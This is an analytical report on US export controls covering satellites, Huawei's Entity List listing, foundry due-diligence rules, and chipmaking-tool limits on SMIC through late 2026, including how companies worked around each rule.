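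The ten-point fall in geostationary satellites seems the fairest figure, because it leaves out the fleets of small, mostly American satellites that raised the totals in the late 1990s. Geostationary satellites are large and expensive, and stay above one point on the equator. Export controls were only one influence on the fall, because European governments were also investing directly in their satellite makers.

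### The satellite "free" of American parts

Foreign companies could escape the munitions rules (ITAR) by not using American parts. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" communications satellite in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched one of the company's satellites in April 2005. According to The Space Review, between the 1999 rule change and 2006 Chinese operators ordered more than six satellites from European and Israeli makers, and none that came under American export rules. Alcatel's share of the market rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

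Customers with no interest in Chinese rockets also turned away from American suppliers. Arabsat, which had traditionally bought from Lockheed Martin, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. "We are the supplier of last choice," one American company told the Bureau of Industry and Security. American companies also told the government that the European Space Agency was paying for substitutes for their products. European engineers redesigned one star tracker, which works out which way a satellite is pointing, to use French components instead of American ones.

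This was threshold gaming against a blanket rule. The rule covered every American satellite part, but it could not cover a French one.

However, the satellites did contain controlled parts. Between 2001 and 2003, Aeroflex, an electronics company in New York State, shipped 100 chips to France for the Spacebus 4000, the model that Thales sold as unrestricted. The chips were hardened against radiation, customised for that satellite and later launched into orbit from China. In July 2013 Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, half of it suspended, to settle 158 charges covering these and other exports, SpaceNews reported. The State Department announced the settlement on 9 August. The same day Thales, which had already dropped the product line, said that its American suppliers had been labelling munitions as commercial or dual-use goods since about 2000.

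It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Aeroflex disclosed nearly all the violations itself. It had relied on Commerce Department guidance, although only the State Department could decide what counted as a munition. But the State Department had told Aeroflex that one of its circuits was a munition, and the company did not apply that ruling to similar products. It also shipped parts for Indian satellites while a ruling on them was pending.

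Thales argued for years that the State Department was adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop sales to China, and European Space Agency officials agreed, according to SpaceNews. Before Thales changed its position, the State Department had threatened to refuse export licences to the company's American suppliers, according to an email obtained by Reuters and reported in Evertiq's *U.S. may deny Thales export licenses*. The threat gave Thales a strong reason to settle. Export Law Blog accepted that the Spacebus chips were munitions but found it unclear what evidence the government had that most of the other parts were designed for space.

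So even a rule covering every satellite part depended on a fine distinction between a part designed for satellites and a tough part that someone had put in one. Exporters decided for themselves which kind a part was, and the government first penalised one for getting it wrong after about twelve years.

### What Congress gave up and what it kept

Attempts to loosen the rule began almost at once. Bills in 2000 and 2001 to return communications satellites to Commerce Department control failed, as did a 2004 measure to let companies send marketing material to close allies without a licence. The Obama administration began a wider reform of export controls in 2009, and Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risk of taking satellites off the munitions list.

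Their 2012 report went beyond industry's complaints about lost business, concluding that munitions controls on ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites brought no noticeable security benefit, because foreign companies sold equivalents. The controls also did some harm, since Washington learned less about other countries' satellites when they contained no American parts. The departments still thought such satellites could give a country new to space basic military communications or a means of jamming. They wanted to keep strict controls on sales to China, which they said was actively seeking American space technology.

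Congress followed both parts of the advice. A law that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013 repealed the 1999 requirement and let the President move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. It also barred satellite exports, directly or through another country, to China, North Korea or any state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. According to Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls*, the law also banned launches from those countries or on their governments' rockets, but let the President waive this ban case by case in the national interest.

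The State and Commerce Departments wrote the new rules in 2014, and most commercial satellites and their parts moved from State's control list to Commerce's that November. Exports to every country except Canada still needed a licence, but many shipments to the 36 friendly countries could now go under an exception. Foreign products could again contain a limited share of American content without needing a US licence, though slides by Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce, put the limit for China at zero. In the departments' example, a European company would need a licence to send China a satellite containing even one specially designed American connector, and officials would refuse it by default.

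The satellites that stayed on the munitions list were mainly those with military or intelligence uses, and the government used numerical limits to separate some of them from commercial satellites. Like the earlier limits on computer speed, these could become outdated as technology improved. The U.S. State Department's *Public Notice 9688* raised one limit on the aperture of satellite optics, the width of the opening that gathers light, from 0.35 to 0.50 metres because the technology had advanced. A commenter had asked for 1.1 metres.

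Only one of the two kinds of breadth in the 1999 rule lasted. Congress abandoned the control on every part after fourteen years but kept the ban on China. Both were set by statute, so that does not by itself explain why the ban survived.

Who was losing sales seems a better explanation. The control on parts hurt American companies' sales to Europe, Canada and Japan, and the Pentagon supported the companies' lobbyists. Those companies had sold no satellites to Chinese operators since 1999, so by 2012 they had little Chinese business left to lose. Hoffner goes further, arguing that the ban on China made the reform possible. Kevin Wolf said in 2016 that keeping the embargo on China had been a legal condition of loosening anything else.

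The ban appears to be still in force in 2026. The Commerce Department's satellite rules apply it through the State Department's list of countries barred from receiving American arms. China was still on that list in August, when BAE Systems' American subsidiary agreed to pay $36 million over charges that included sending technical data to China, according to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026).

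It is much less certain whether the ban has held China back. China responded to the 1999 rule partly by investing in a large communications satellite of its own, the DFH-4. By 2006 it had found customers for the satellite in Nigeria and Venezuela, which were wary of American export policy. Hoffner suspects that American makers may be giving up the Chinese market for little benefit, and in 2020 he recommended that the government study how much the rules had slowed China.

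## Huawei and the Entity List

The Entity List names particular buyers rather than covering a whole category of goods, as the satellite law did. In May 2019 the United States added Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, to the list. For about a year afterwards, a chipmaker in Taiwan could still legally make processors that Huawei had designed. BIS closed that gap with two more rules, but Huawei later got chips from the same chipmaker through another company's order.

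### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments have seats, as does the Treasury in some cases. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any single department can keep a company on the list. The committee can add a company without a conviction, but it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

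According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), in Huawei's case the committee cited a New York indictment that charged the company on 13 counts, including supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence. The committee also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, reasoning that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the listing. From 16 May, exporters needed a licence to send any of these companies anything the US regulations covered, however ordinary, and officials would refuse applications by default.

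The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) softened the listing within a week by issuing a temporary general licence. Without having to apply, companies could keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones people already owned. The bureau wanted to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers, and it kept extending the licence until August 2020.

Many of Huawei's American customers were small. As many as a quarter of the country's rural phone carriers used its equipment, according to one estimate in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). When BIS asked for comments on the licence, all 13 companies and trade associations that replied supported it. BIS let it expire anyway, keeping only a provision for research into security flaws.

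### The chips from Taiwan

The bigger weakness was that the listing applied only to goods under American jurisdiction. That included foreign products if they contained enough American content or met the terms of an older foreign direct product rule, which mainly concerned goods controlled for national security reasons. A phone processor made in Taiwan could easily fall outside both categories.

Huawei designed many of its own processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, but relied on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), made Huawei's first Ascend 910, an AI processor, until 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025).

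BIS targeted this arrangement on 15 May 2020, a year after the listing, with a new direct product rule. The rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), covered foreign-made chips built from a design by Huawei or one of its listed affiliates if the factory used essential equipment derived from specified American technology or software. It also covered the designs themselves if Huawei had made them with certain American design software.

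If HiSilicon sent a design to a foundry that used machines from California, the foundry now needed an American licence to deliver the chips to Huawei. The foundry needed no licence under this rule if Huawei bought a processor that a Taiwanese company had designed, even if it was made on the same machines. A grace period let foundries deliver chips until 14 September if they had started making them before 15 May, which gave Huawei four months to build up stocks.

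Some commenters on the May rule pointed out ways Huawei could keep buying. On 17 August BIS removed the condition about who had designed the chip. A foreign factory using the specified American technology now needed a licence if it knew that its product would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the sale. One commenter asked how a company could "delve that deeply" into its customers' supply chains. BIS replied that its existing "know your customer" guidance explained how much checking was necessary.

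An industry association asked BIS to exempt chips made with manufacturing technology from 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted the control to cover foreign-made goods as broadly as American ones. By August 2020, the control on Huawei applied to a narrow set of companies but covered nearly all goods.

It could be that broad because, BIS maintains, nobody can make advanced chips without American technology, software or tools.

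### Licences for older products

Under the August rule, officials would consider licences case by case for foreign-made items that could support only 4G or earlier equipment, but would presume denial for 5G. Press reports described licences for Qualcomm to sell Huawei 4G phone chips and for Intel to sell it laptop processors. In 2024 the press reported that the Commerce Department had revoked some of these licences.

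By the time of the revocation, Huawei no longer depended entirely on foreign processors for its phones. Its Mate 60 Pro of 2023 contained a processor made in China. Allowing sales of older chips lets American companies keep some sales and gives the buyer less reason to develop a substitute, but much of the second benefit had probably disappeared by 2024.

### Names that were missing

Listing Huawei did not automatically list the companies it owned. BIS added 46 affiliates in August 2019 and another 38 in August 2020, many of them cloud computing businesses. That brought the total to 152 affiliates in fifteen months. Even after the first 114 were listed, the law firm Covington warned clients in *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule* (2020) that some Huawei subsidiaries were not on the list.

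Companies that worked with Huawei but had no obvious ownership link to it were harder to restrict. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a group of Chinese chip factories linked to Huawei. BIS had listed some of them, such as PengChip, but others, including SwaySure, Pensun and Qingdao Si'En, presented themselves as independent and could buy foreign equipment with few or no restrictions. BIS listed those three in December 2024, along with more than a hundred other companies.

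That was five and a half years after Huawei's own listing, but not all of the gap was official delay. Officials cannot list a factory before it is founded, and they then need evidence linking it to Huawei. Meanwhile the factory can buy machines that will last for years, and it keeps them even if it is later listed.

Listing companies by name can also restrict the wrong one. In November 2025 BIS took the Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, off the Entity List. It also deleted six Arrow names that had been listed as aliases of an unrelated company, Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). The Hong Kong company stayed on the list.

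### Two million dies through another company's order

The most serious known failure of the Huawei controls involved the Ascend 910B, a successor to the AI processor that TSMC made until 2020. Each processor contains a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, packaged with stacks of fast memory. Huawei was supposed to be getting its new dies from a Chinese foundry.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei 910B. The die reportedly matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

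In March 2025 CSIS published a much larger claim. Government officials had told its researchers that TSMC made more than two million 910B dies for Huawei shell companies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the number above 2.9 million. It is unclear how many of the dies went through Sophgo's order rather than through other companies.

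Huawei's best processor, the newer Ascend 910C, joins two dies, so two million dies would make at most one million processors. The CSIS researchers estimated that Huawei could make about 750,000, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The higher die count would raise the upper limit to 1.45 million.

A later teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C as well. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said these were the same dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. That is consistent with Huawei working through a stockpile. The authorities could stop further deliveries, but Huawei kept the dies it already had.

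BIS later explained how a customer could mislead a foundry. The controls on AI chips depended on performance, which a foundry might know only from what the customer told it. Contracts could prevent the foundry from studying the design file, and even with the file, it could struggle to predict the finished chip's performance. Another company could then package several harmless-looking dies into a controlled product.

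These difficulties are real, but they do not fully explain this case. TSMC had made the earlier Ascend 910, and an unfamiliar customer ordering very large numbers of big AI dies ought to have attracted attention. BIS had already told foundries to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that chips are made of) as a warning sign. It found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit, so a customer trying to evade the controls could avoid the warning by ordering a die with just under 50 billion.

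### Making the foundry presume the worst

In January 2025 BIS changed who had to prove what. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and packaging companies had to presume that certain chips were controlled AI chips for data centres. The presumption covered logic chips, the kind that process data, if a foundry made them with "16/14 nanometre" technology or anything more advanced. (The numbers are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller ones are newer.) Companies would need a licence to ship these chips anywhere in the world unless they could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

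- **A trusted designer.** BIS had approved the company that designed the chip, or the designer met conditions for "authorised" status.
- **A check by the foundry.** The foundry confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the standard limit.
- **A check by an approved packaging company.** A packager on BIS's list assembled the chip and confirmed that it was below the same limit.

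A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and can work out the transistor count with the packager. Both are much harder for a customer to lie about than performance, though neither measures how well a chip runs AI. Because the limit applied to the finished chip, a customer could not escape it by ordering the parts separately.

At the same time, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and 2 under Singapore. The new presumption was the more important change. It subjected buyers unknown to BIS to more checks than approved buyers, so officials did not have to identify the next front company first.

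The list of approved designers took time to fill. A designer could have authorised status while BIS considered its application for approval. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, from April 2026, this status was to lapse 180 days after the designer applied. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026. In the meantime, small designers without approval mainly relied on the two transistor checks.

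On 19 November 2026, BIS removed those two checks for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and for those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Their chips can now overcome the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorised, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the rule.

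The target was a Chinese-owned shell company in South-East Asia that ordered AI chips from Korea or Taiwan, splitting them up to keep each below the transistor limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the narrower options depend on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS has therefore added a geographical limit to a rule that began with technical ones. A front company that convincingly claims to have an owner in Japan, for example, can still use all three routes. Some of the burden falls on honest small designers in the five added countries, and 이 reports concern in South Korea about lost business for Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies.

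### The 50 percent rule

BIS made a broader attempt to fix the problem of missing names in September 2025. Under its "affiliates rule", any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military buyers would face the same restrictions as its owners. *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) explains that ownership could be direct or through other companies. Exporters now had to find out who owned a customer, because searching for its name was no longer enough.

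The rule probably reached thousands of firms, though nobody can count them exactly because Chinese ownership records are incomplete. BIS individually named 152 affiliates of Huawei alone. Most listed companies are smaller than Huawei, but there are far more than a hundred of them. If just a hundred other listed groups had fifty unlisted majority-owned subsidiaries each, the rule would have added 5,000 companies.

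Companies can also get around the rule's 50 percent threshold. A company on the Entity List could sell part of a subsidiary, keep 49 percent, and still have a great deal of influence over it. The rule would probably not have covered the order for Huawei's dies either, unless Huawei owned at least half of the company that placed it. It would have been more useful against new subsidiaries, because the restrictions would have applied to them from the day they opened.

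The rule was in force for only six weeks, so there was little time to find out. It took effect on 29 September, with a temporary licence for some transactions until 28 November, according to Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025). After talks with China in Kuala Lumpur, the United States agreed to suspend the rule as part of a trade truce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November.

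The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no security reason for the extension, and it had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule. On the day BIS published the extension, China announced that it would also extend its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

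The suspension of the affiliates rule is as clear a case of political erosion as the computer limits of 2001, but the pressure came mainly from China. It also suggests that a broader rule is not necessarily harder to bargain away. The affiliates rule affected thousands of Chinese companies at once, so China had a lot to gain from its suspension, while Huawei's own listing stayed in place.

### Did the listing hurt Huawei or help it?

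The direct product rules hurt Huawei. It lost legal access to the world's best foundry, and its revenue fell sharply in 2021. Part of that fall came from its sale of the Honor phone brand in late 2020, but Huawei had sold Honor largely because it could not get enough parts. American officials have since tried to repeat what CSIS calls the "Huawei effect", in which foreign suppliers shun a listed company.

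The argument that the listing created a rival starts with the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's leading foundry, made its processor with 7-nanometre technology, roughly the generation that Huawei had bought from TSMC before the rules. The phone appeared about three years after the August 2020 rule. Huawei-linked factories have also been trying to replace other foreign suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have capacity for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

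Huawei's AI chip shipments in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of what China could make by itself, because the company had a large stockpile of dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at 2.9 million dies. It also estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Even if every processor had used two dies, the total would have been 2.62 million, which is less than the stockpile. The stockpile did not supply everything, since some dies are lost in packaging and some of those Huawei used came from SMIC.

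Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon was already designing advanced chips when the United States listed it in 2019, but the listing gave Huawei a strong reason to help build chip factories in China. The later restrictions on selling the best American AI chips to China probably did more for Huawei's AI business, because they left Chinese customers looking for other suppliers. In early 2025, however, sources told CSIS that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, thought Huawei's chips and software were years from being a viable alternative.

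By 2025 the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output was high-bandwidth memory, according to SemiAnalysis. Controls that targeted Huawei by name had not worked well for this memory. The August 2020 rule should have stopped Korean manufacturers from knowingly supplying memory for Huawei's processors without a licence, yet the 910C contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Other Chinese companies could legally buy such memory until December 2024, when the United States restricted sales to the whole country. By then Huawei had stored enough for more than a year of production, according to CSIS findings reported in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

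Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, may be the best sign of what the company has lost. It uses Huawei's own memory and is expected to rely much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies so that more of them would work, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

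## Chipmaking tools: stopping advanced factories but not older ones

After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei's best alternative was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. American officials then tried to stop SMIC from making advanced chips while letting it keep making older ones, although factories use mostly the same machines for both.

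### What a node is

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Node names such as "28 nanometre" and "7 nanometre" once described the size of a feature on the chip but are now just labels, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Each node is a recipe of hundreds of steps in which a factory lays down thin films, prints patterns on them with light, etches some of the material away and inspects the result. A newer node needs more steps and finer tolerances, but few new kinds of machine.

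Nearly all the equipment that can make 10-nanometre chips can also make 14-nanometre ones, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Factories sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of it when they move between the two, which the industry calls "capex recycling". An official reading a licence application for an etching machine therefore can't tell from the machine which chips it will make, so a limit based on the node restricts what the buyer does with the machine after delivery.

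### "Uniquely required"

In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List, citing evidence of dealings with Chinese military industry. By default, the bureau would deny export licences only for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", meaning 10 nanometres and below, and it would consider all other items case by case.

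The law firm Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021) illustrates the standard with a car that can do 300 miles per hour. The engine makes that speed possible, but it is "uniquely" required for it only if it runs at 300 and at no other speed. Few chipmaking machines are limited to advanced chips in this way. The paper also reports that a senior BIS official told companies that a tool usable on both sides of the 10-nanometre line would escape the strict policy, and on another occasion told them the opposite.

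Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth more than $41 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). That was about 90 percent of the applications. Companies don't always ship everything a licence allows, so actual sales may have been much lower. American toolmakers also had factories in Singapore and Malaysia, and some of what they made there needed no licence. Industry sources told CSIS that officials began refusing nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021, a large policy change made without rewording the rule.

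SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, which was between seven and nineteen months after its listing. They were simple chips for mining cryptocurrency, but they were well past the 10-nanometre limit.

### The 2022 limits and the Dutch line

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the controls from one company to the whole of China. It restricted a small group of machines for depositing thin films wherever in the country they were going. For other equipment, exporters could not knowingly supply a factory that made any of the following:

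- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Exporters also needed a licence if they knew a factory made chips but could not tell which node it used. The controls covered spare parts and repairs by Americans, because the Biden administration hoped to push Chinese production back to generations older than 14 nanometres. The storage-chip maker YMTC had to give up plans for a 232-layer chip, at least for a time.

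The Netherlands and Japan supply many of the same tools, and their rules came later. Japan began licensing 23 categories of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch rules took effect that September and gave companies until 1 January 2024 to complete deliveries they already had licences for.

The Dutch rules required a licence to export ASML's NXT:2000i but not its slightly older NXT:1980i. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, and both models are immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, pointed out that TSMC had used the original 1980i to raise its own 7-nanometre production to more than 100,000 wafers a month. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) The rules therefore exempted a machine that could be used for 7-nanometre production. The Dutch government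 extended licensing to the 1980i a year later.

### How to print lines that are too close together

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Deep ultraviolet light is too coarse to print the finest 7-nanometre patterns in one exposure, so chipmakers print them in stages, a technique called multi-patterning. For example, a machine that can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart would need more than one stage to print lines 40 nanometres apart.

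1. Engineers divide the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line, so that the lines on each mask are 80 nanometres apart.
2. They print the first mask and etch its lines into a temporary layer on the wafer.
3. They coat the wafer again and print the second mask, shifted by 40 nanometres so that its lines fall between the first ones.
4. They etch the combined pattern into the chip itself.

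Finer patterns need three or four masks. Each extra mask adds machine time, etching and inspection, and a mask misaligned by a few nanometres can ruin the chip. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, can print many of these layers in one exposure each.

Patel and colleagues estimated that doing without EUV in a 5-nanometre process would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Because lithography is only about 30 percent of the total cost, the whole process would cost nearly a fifth more, plus any losses from additional defective chips.

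### The phone

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, less than eleven months after the October 2022 rules were issued. The American commerce secretary was visiting China at the time. SMIC had made the phone's main processor with its second 7-nanometre process.

The phone is stronger evidence that those rules came too late than that equipment got past them. SMIC had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019, so it already owned nearly all the equipment it needed, and it had been developing this process since at least early 2020. But SMIC was still using American technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply fewer than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometre factory needs.

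Accounts differed on SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that are usable. CSIS's sources put it at about 50 percent, while TSMC had reached 76 percent in 2017. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC's yield was good. They had heard that its defect rate was only about double that of TSMC's newer processes, and they noted that the phones performed much alike. Both accounts could be true, because a defect rate leaves out chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power.

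### The wafer bridge

SMIC makes its most advanced chips at a site in Shanghai called SMIC South. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) that an enclosed bridge with an automated overhead track joined an advanced SMIC factory to a neighbour that officially made only older chips. The track could carry wafers between the two, so in practice they could operate as one factory, but the US government regulated them separately. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in a November 2024 letter that BIS might refuse a machine for SMIC South and then license the same machine for the building next door (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, 2024).

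The bridge made the end-use rule very hard to police, because wafers could travel to a licensed machine that stayed where the exporter had installed it. There is no public information on whether SMIC used the bridge this way. One industry source told CSIS that diversion of parts and materials was "rampant", while others said that rumours about the diversion of complete machines were entirely false.

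In December 2024, four years after SMIC's listing, BIS responded with "Red Flag 27", guidance that told exporters to treat a physical connection to an advanced factory as a warning sign. That test could miss factories that are close together but not connected. Patel and colleagues had also described a Huawei-linked company, Pengjin, building a factory across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips, and lorries could carry goods between the two. According to Tom's Hardware, Representative John Moolenaar complained that the new rules still treated SMIC's sites inconsistently.

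### Buying before the rules changed

Chinese companies could see each restriction coming. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022. It imported $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect, and most of that came from those two countries. Toolmakers called such orders "non-market demand" because the buyers had strategic reasons for placing them. The buying continued in 2024, when Patel and colleagues estimated that factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools, more than half of it on American ones. These factories had bought almost nothing two years earlier.

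Tech and Business' *Senate Bill Would Ban US Exports of DUV Chipmaking Equipment to China* cites an NBC News figure of $51.1 billion for China's imports of chipmaking tools in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016. Stockpiling cannot explain all of this growth, since China was also building many factories for ordinary chips. Some of the 2023 increase reflected a switch from American to Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

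The toolmakers lobbied against the controls while business was very good. Two California members of Congress warned that some companies risked a "death spiral". Applied Materials, one of the largest toolmakers, estimated that the rules had shut it out of more than 10 percent of the Chinese market. But its customers in China were buying while they still could, and in 2023 it grew faster than the industry for the fifth year running.

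### December 2024: tools for any node, and memory

In December 2024 BIS partly stopped separating old nodes from new ones. According to CSIS, it added a category for "node-agnostic" tools, which are useful in both kinds of factory, and aimed it particularly at multi-patterning. BIS also wrote a direct product rule for chipmaking equipment made abroad. Until then, the American company Lam Research could legally sell an advanced Chinese factory an etching chamber made in Malaysia that it could not ship from the United States, as long as no American took part in the sale or installation.

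The other new target was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor. Ordinary memory delivers about 25 gigabytes a second, while these stacks can deliver more than 3,000. Without them, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS restricted sales of HBM2E and more advanced versions to all of China, where companies could not yet make them well. Three companies supplied virtually the whole market in 2023, with SK Hynix holding 53 percent, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent.

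The memory control was easier to enforce than a limit on nodes, because an inspector can identify an HBM2E stack without knowing its intended use. It may also have had more effect, given how short of this memory Huawei was by 2025. China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, is improving. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026. But the products it announced were ordinary memory chips, which, unlike HBM, don't have to work in tall stacks.

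### SMIC in 2026

SMIC's business is thriving, but much of its production is of older chips, which the United States never meant to stop, so its results don't show how well it makes newer ones. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter and that its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, of which 90.8 percent came from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

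Its technology has improved more slowly. In 2023 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC and Huawei to have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, using a process called N+3. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses N+3, but a teardown described by Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, found that the process is still in the 7-nanometre class, although it packs circuits more densely than before. The teardown also found that the chip is well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2018 and 5-nanometre chips in 2020.

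Production volume is also limited. About fifteen Chinese designers of AI chips are competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. SemiAnalysis's more generous 2025 forecast covered only Huawei's chips, and SMIC now has many other customers for this capacity. SMIC publishes no yields for these lines, but designers' choices suggest that defects are still a problem. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies joined by advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields, and Huawei seems to have taken this approach with its latest AI processor.

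The controls failed by the Biden administration's own standard, since SMIC's best technology advanced when it was supposed to go backwards. They did better at keeping advanced production small and expensive, and the limit on volume probably matters more than the added cost. CSIS calculated that $4.2 billion a year would buy the entire output of a 7-nanometre factory making 35,000 wafers a month, at the price Apple paid TSMC. The Chinese government can easily afford that, but it has more trouble adding capacity when foreign companies are barred from selling it the machines. Each year of legal sales before a rule took effect therefore seriously weakened the controls.

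### Towards a country-wide ban

Congress may now replace the factory-based limits with bans on whole types of tool. The original MATCH Act of March 2026 would have banned shipments of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which cut very deep holes for storage chips, to anywhere in China. It also named five Chinese chipmakers and covered every factory they run, according to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Covering every factory would make a wafer bridge irrelevant. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington applied its own to their companies.

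An amendment has already narrowed the bill by removing its blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the Dutch trade minister planned to spend two days in Washington in December trying to stop the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027.

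The annual defence bill released on 8 December includes a version, which the House could vote on within days. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called it softer than the original but said it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

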